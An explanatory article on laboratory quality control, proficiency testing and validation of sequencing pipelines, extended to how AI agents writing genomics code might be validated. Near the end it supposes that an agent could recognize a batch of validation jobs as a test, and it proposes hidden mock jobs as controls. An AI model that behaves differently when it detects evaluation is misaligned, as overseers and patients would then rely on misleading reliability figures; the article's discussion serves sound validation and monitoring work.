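A validated method can still fail on a particular day, so laboratories also need rules for when a control result should stop them from reporting. Many medical laboratories use rules that James Westgard and colleagues published in 1981. Suppose the 10-unit control normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.15. Two of the rules reject a run if:

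- one reading is more than 3 standard deviations from the average (below 9.55 or above 10.45)
- two readings in a row are more than 2 standard deviations from the average on the same side (both below 9.70 or both above 10.30)

The second rule can catch a small, persistent fault. The script that left out the background subtraction gave a control reading of about 10.4, which passes the first rule, but within a few runs two readings in a row would probably exceed 10.30.

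Rejecting every run with a control reading more than 2 standard deviations from the mean would also catch this fault sooner, but it would reject about 5% of sound runs with one control and 9% with two.

### Scoring a proficiency test

The organizer of a proficiency test sends the same material to many laboratories and often scores each numerical result like this:

z = (reported value − assigned value) / σ

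The assigned value is the organizer's best estimate of the right answer, and σ is the standard deviation the organizer allows. A score between −2 and 2 is usually satisfactory. A score with an absolute value between 2 and 3 is questionable, and one with an absolute value of 3 or more is unsatisfactory.

If the assigned value is 50, σ is 2.5 and a laboratory reports 56, the score is (56 − 50) / 2.5 = 2.4, which is questionable. This is a reason to look for a fault but doesn't prove there is one. A sound laboratory whose results vary by exactly the allowed amount will score above 2 or below −2 in about 5% of tests. Five scores in a row near 1.5 would be stronger evidence of a fault, even though each one passes, because random errors rarely fall that far to the same side five times in a row.

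The verdict also depends on the limits. With σ at 3.5, the same result scores 1.7 and is satisfactory. Some programmes use fixed limits instead. If this one allowed a 10% error, the highest acceptable result would be 55, and the laboratory would fail.

### Do laboratories treat test samples differently?

US rules require laboratories to treat proficiency samples like patient samples, but staff can usually recognize them. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes one form of special treatment, in which a laboratory measures a test sample several times and reports the average, but measures a routine sample only once. Averaging four readings halves the random error, so a laboratory whose single readings fall outside the acceptable limits 5% of the time would almost never report an average outside them.

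*Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (Parsons, Reilly and colleagues, 2001) measured how laboratories' results differ when they know a sample is a test. The researchers sent up to 42 laboratories the same blood samples twice, once openly and once disguised as patients' samples. The laboratories got unacceptable results for 4.5% of the open samples and 17.7% of the disguised ones. In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories performed significantly differently in the two tests, and seven passed the open test but would have failed the disguised one. The researchers concluded that about 60% of laboratories made special efforts with open samples, though most of the differences were too small to matter clinically.

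The US Environmental Protection Agency's *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001) describes a similar trial that the agency ran with paint and dust. All the laboratories had passed an announced test. When their customers secretly included samples from the same batches in ordinary orders, about 11% of the results fell outside the accepted ranges. Some of the difference between the two results may be due to chance, because the announced test included only one sample of each type per laboratory.

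Blind tests can still give a flattering result if the scoring is lenient. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes 51 mock cases that the Houston Forensic Science Center mixed with real ones. Examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether they came from the same gun. They never wrongly reported or ruled out a match. However, they answered "inconclusive" for 31% of the pairs from the same gun and 74% of the pairs from different guns, and the programme counted these answers as satisfactory when they followed the field's standards. Some items were deliberately difficult, so many of these answers may have been reasonable, but the absence of wrong answers doesn't show that examiners can usually tell when two bullets came from different guns.

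### Validating sequencing software

Clinical sequencing laboratories apply these methods to software. *Standards and Guidelines for Validating Next-Generation Sequencing Bioinformatics Pipelines* (Roy, Coldren and colleagues, 2018) gives 17 recommendations from two US professional bodies, the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) and the College of American Pathologists (CAP). A laboratory develops and adjusts its pipeline, then locks the software versions and settings, and only then validates it. Validation must use the same computers and software that the laboratory will use for patients. Any later change to the code, even to one line, calls for an appropriate amount of revalidation.

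The recommendations also include a formula for the number of known variants to test:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(P)

To show with 95% confidence that its pipeline detects at least 95% of variants, a laboratory must test the pipeline on 59 known variants, and the pipeline must find all of them. The laboratory needs a separate set for each type of variant. A pipeline that detected only 95% of variants would pass this test less than 5% of the time. If the pipeline misses one, the laboratory must investigate, and it can't substitute another sample unless the original was damaged or unsuitable.

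Roy and colleagues allow simulated data only as a supplement to real human samples. *When tests don't fit the rules* takes a similar position on sequencing tests that search for any microbe. Simulated data can help cover organisms that the laboratory hasn't tested physically, but the process still needs an end-to-end test.

Some recommendations address errors that produce no warning. A common type of sequencing file has no marker for its end, so it can look complete even if a transfer stopped early. Roy and colleagues therefore require a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, which will almost certainly differ if any data are missing. When a test covers the sex chromosomes, they also require laboratories to check that the patient's recorded sex matches the DNA, which can reveal swapped samples.

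These recommendations rely heavily on the experience of the experts who wrote them. Their literature search found only 14 suitable validation studies, which used widely varying methods.

### Sending data files instead of samples

Proficiency tests can check the software separately by sending every laboratory the same data. *Four-Year Laboratory Performance of the First College of American Pathologists In Silico* (2023) covers 78 laboratories that analysed files with planted cancer mutations. The laboratories found 90.0% of the mutations in files for one sequencing system and 94.8% in files for another, and correctly reported no mutation in 99.8% of the negative checks. Most missed mutations either changed several neighbouring bases or were planted in fewer than 25% of the reads.

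A data file also tests how people use the software and report its results. In *An Initial Survey of the Performances of Exome Variant Analysis*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2020) sent files from real patients to laboratories in China. Of the 49 that returned usable results, 42 found every variant that explained the patients' conditions. One laboratory missed a variant because its annotation script had a bug that randomly stopped the script when processing data from a child and both parents. Two others found the right variant but wrote down the wrong one.

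Testing in stages can help locate a fault. In *NGS-Based S. aureus Typing and Outbreak Analysis in Clinical Microbiology Laboratories*, Swiss laboratories first sequenced bacteria themselves, then received raw data files, and finally received assembled sequences and lists of variants. A laboratory that fails with the raw files but succeeds with the processed ones probably has a fault in the steps between them. A researcher could test an agent the same way.

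The organizer also needs a reliable answer. *Next-Generation Sequencing Somatic and Germline Assay Troubleshooting Guide Derived From Proficiency Testing* (Nardi, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2022) describes a position in the gene *PRSS1* where 48 laboratories reported a variant and 44 reported none. The gene has near-copies elsewhere in the genome, and whether the software reported the variant depended on which version of the reference genome it used. One laboratory checked with an older sequencing method and found no variant in the gene. If the organizer had used the majority answer, it would probably have marked the wrong laboratories as correct.

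### Can an agent be validated like a laboratory method?

A validated method stays fixed until someone changes it, but an agent's model, instructions and code can all change between runs. A laboratory could freeze the agent's script, run controls with every run or requalify the agent after each model update.

Freezing the script fits the existing system best. Under the AMP/CAP recommendations, an agent could edit its code freely during development, because validation begins only after the laboratory locks the final version. If the agent corrects the script after a failure, the next validation needs some new samples.

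Validation is harder when the next dataset needs a different script. The ICH guideline allows a shorter validation when a company uses an established method for a new purpose and can justify testing less. Similarly, a laboratory could keep a validated core of the pipeline and let the agent write only the part that reads new files. The laboratory would then test that part and run a control through the whole pipeline.

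Another option is to give the agent a fixed description of the method and let it carry out the work. Personal Genomics Zone's *The Future of Biology Is Agentic* (2026) summarizes a talk by the genomics researcher Manuel Corpas about a test of eight language models on one narrow task, predicting how people's genes would affect their response to drugs. Average accuracy was 92.4% without a written specification and 100% with one. Separately, potentially lethal errors disappeared only when the specification included data about different populations.

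If the agent still writes new code for every run, each run needs its own controls. The rule about two readings in a row no longer works well, because the readings come from different scripts. The laboratory can still catch a large error in one run, but it loses its main way of noticing a small, persistent one.

Requalifying the agent on 59 new test jobs, the number from the AMP/CAP formula, can show only that it fails on less than 5% of similar jobs, which may not be good enough. Adding controls to each run can reduce the risk further. If the agent fails on 5% of jobs, and the controls catch 80% of those failures without rejecting any sound results, about 1% of the results that pass will be wrong, compared with 5% without the controls.

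Mixing mock jobs with real ones, as in Houston, could reveal a model update that the supplier didn't announce. Suppose 5% of an agent's 200 monthly jobs, or 10, are mock jobs, and the laboratory investigates whenever the agent fails three or more of them in a month. If the agent's success rate fell from 95% to 70%, the laboratory would investigate in 62% of months, compared with about 1% before the change. If the rate fell only to 90%, it would investigate in 7% of months.

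Collecting 59 results at this pace would take six months, and the model might change before then. The laboratory could instead start the agent 59 times in one afternoon, which is a practical advantage over testing people. But the agent might recognize such a batch as a test, so the laboratory would still need some hidden controls.

### Rules, drafts and proposals

US law requires laboratories to run controls, and the ICH guideline is in effect for drug applications in the European Union. The AMP/CAP recommendations are professional advice.

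In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on planned changes to medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes to its model and the tests the changed model must pass. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The guidance isn't binding, but Congress had already written such plans into law in 2022. A plan like this could cover model updates that the manufacturer controls, but it would be harder to apply to a model that an outside supplier changes without notice.

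In January 2025, the FDA proposed in a draft that drug companies using AI to support an application should first define the model's role and the risk if it is wrong, then provide evidence to match. The draft did not cover AI used to discover drugs. In July, European regulators published a draft annex to the rules for manufacturing medicines. For critical uses, it would have allowed only models that stay fixed and always give the same output for the same input, and it explicitly excluded language models. A fixed script written by an agent might avoid that restriction if it didn't call a language model when it ran, but it would still need validation as ordinary software.

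Researchers have also proposed matching the amount of validation to the result's intended use. In *Cell Genomics* in July 2026, Corpas, Guio and Fatumo argued that AI agents have moved the main difficulty in genomics from building pipelines to validating them. Corpas's *What Is Agentic Genomics?* describes their framework as having research-grade, benchmarked and clinical-grade tiers. Base by Base's *Agentic genomics* (2026) reports that none of the systems they surveyed (CellAtria, AutoBA, Bio-Copilot and ClawBio) had reached the clinical tier.
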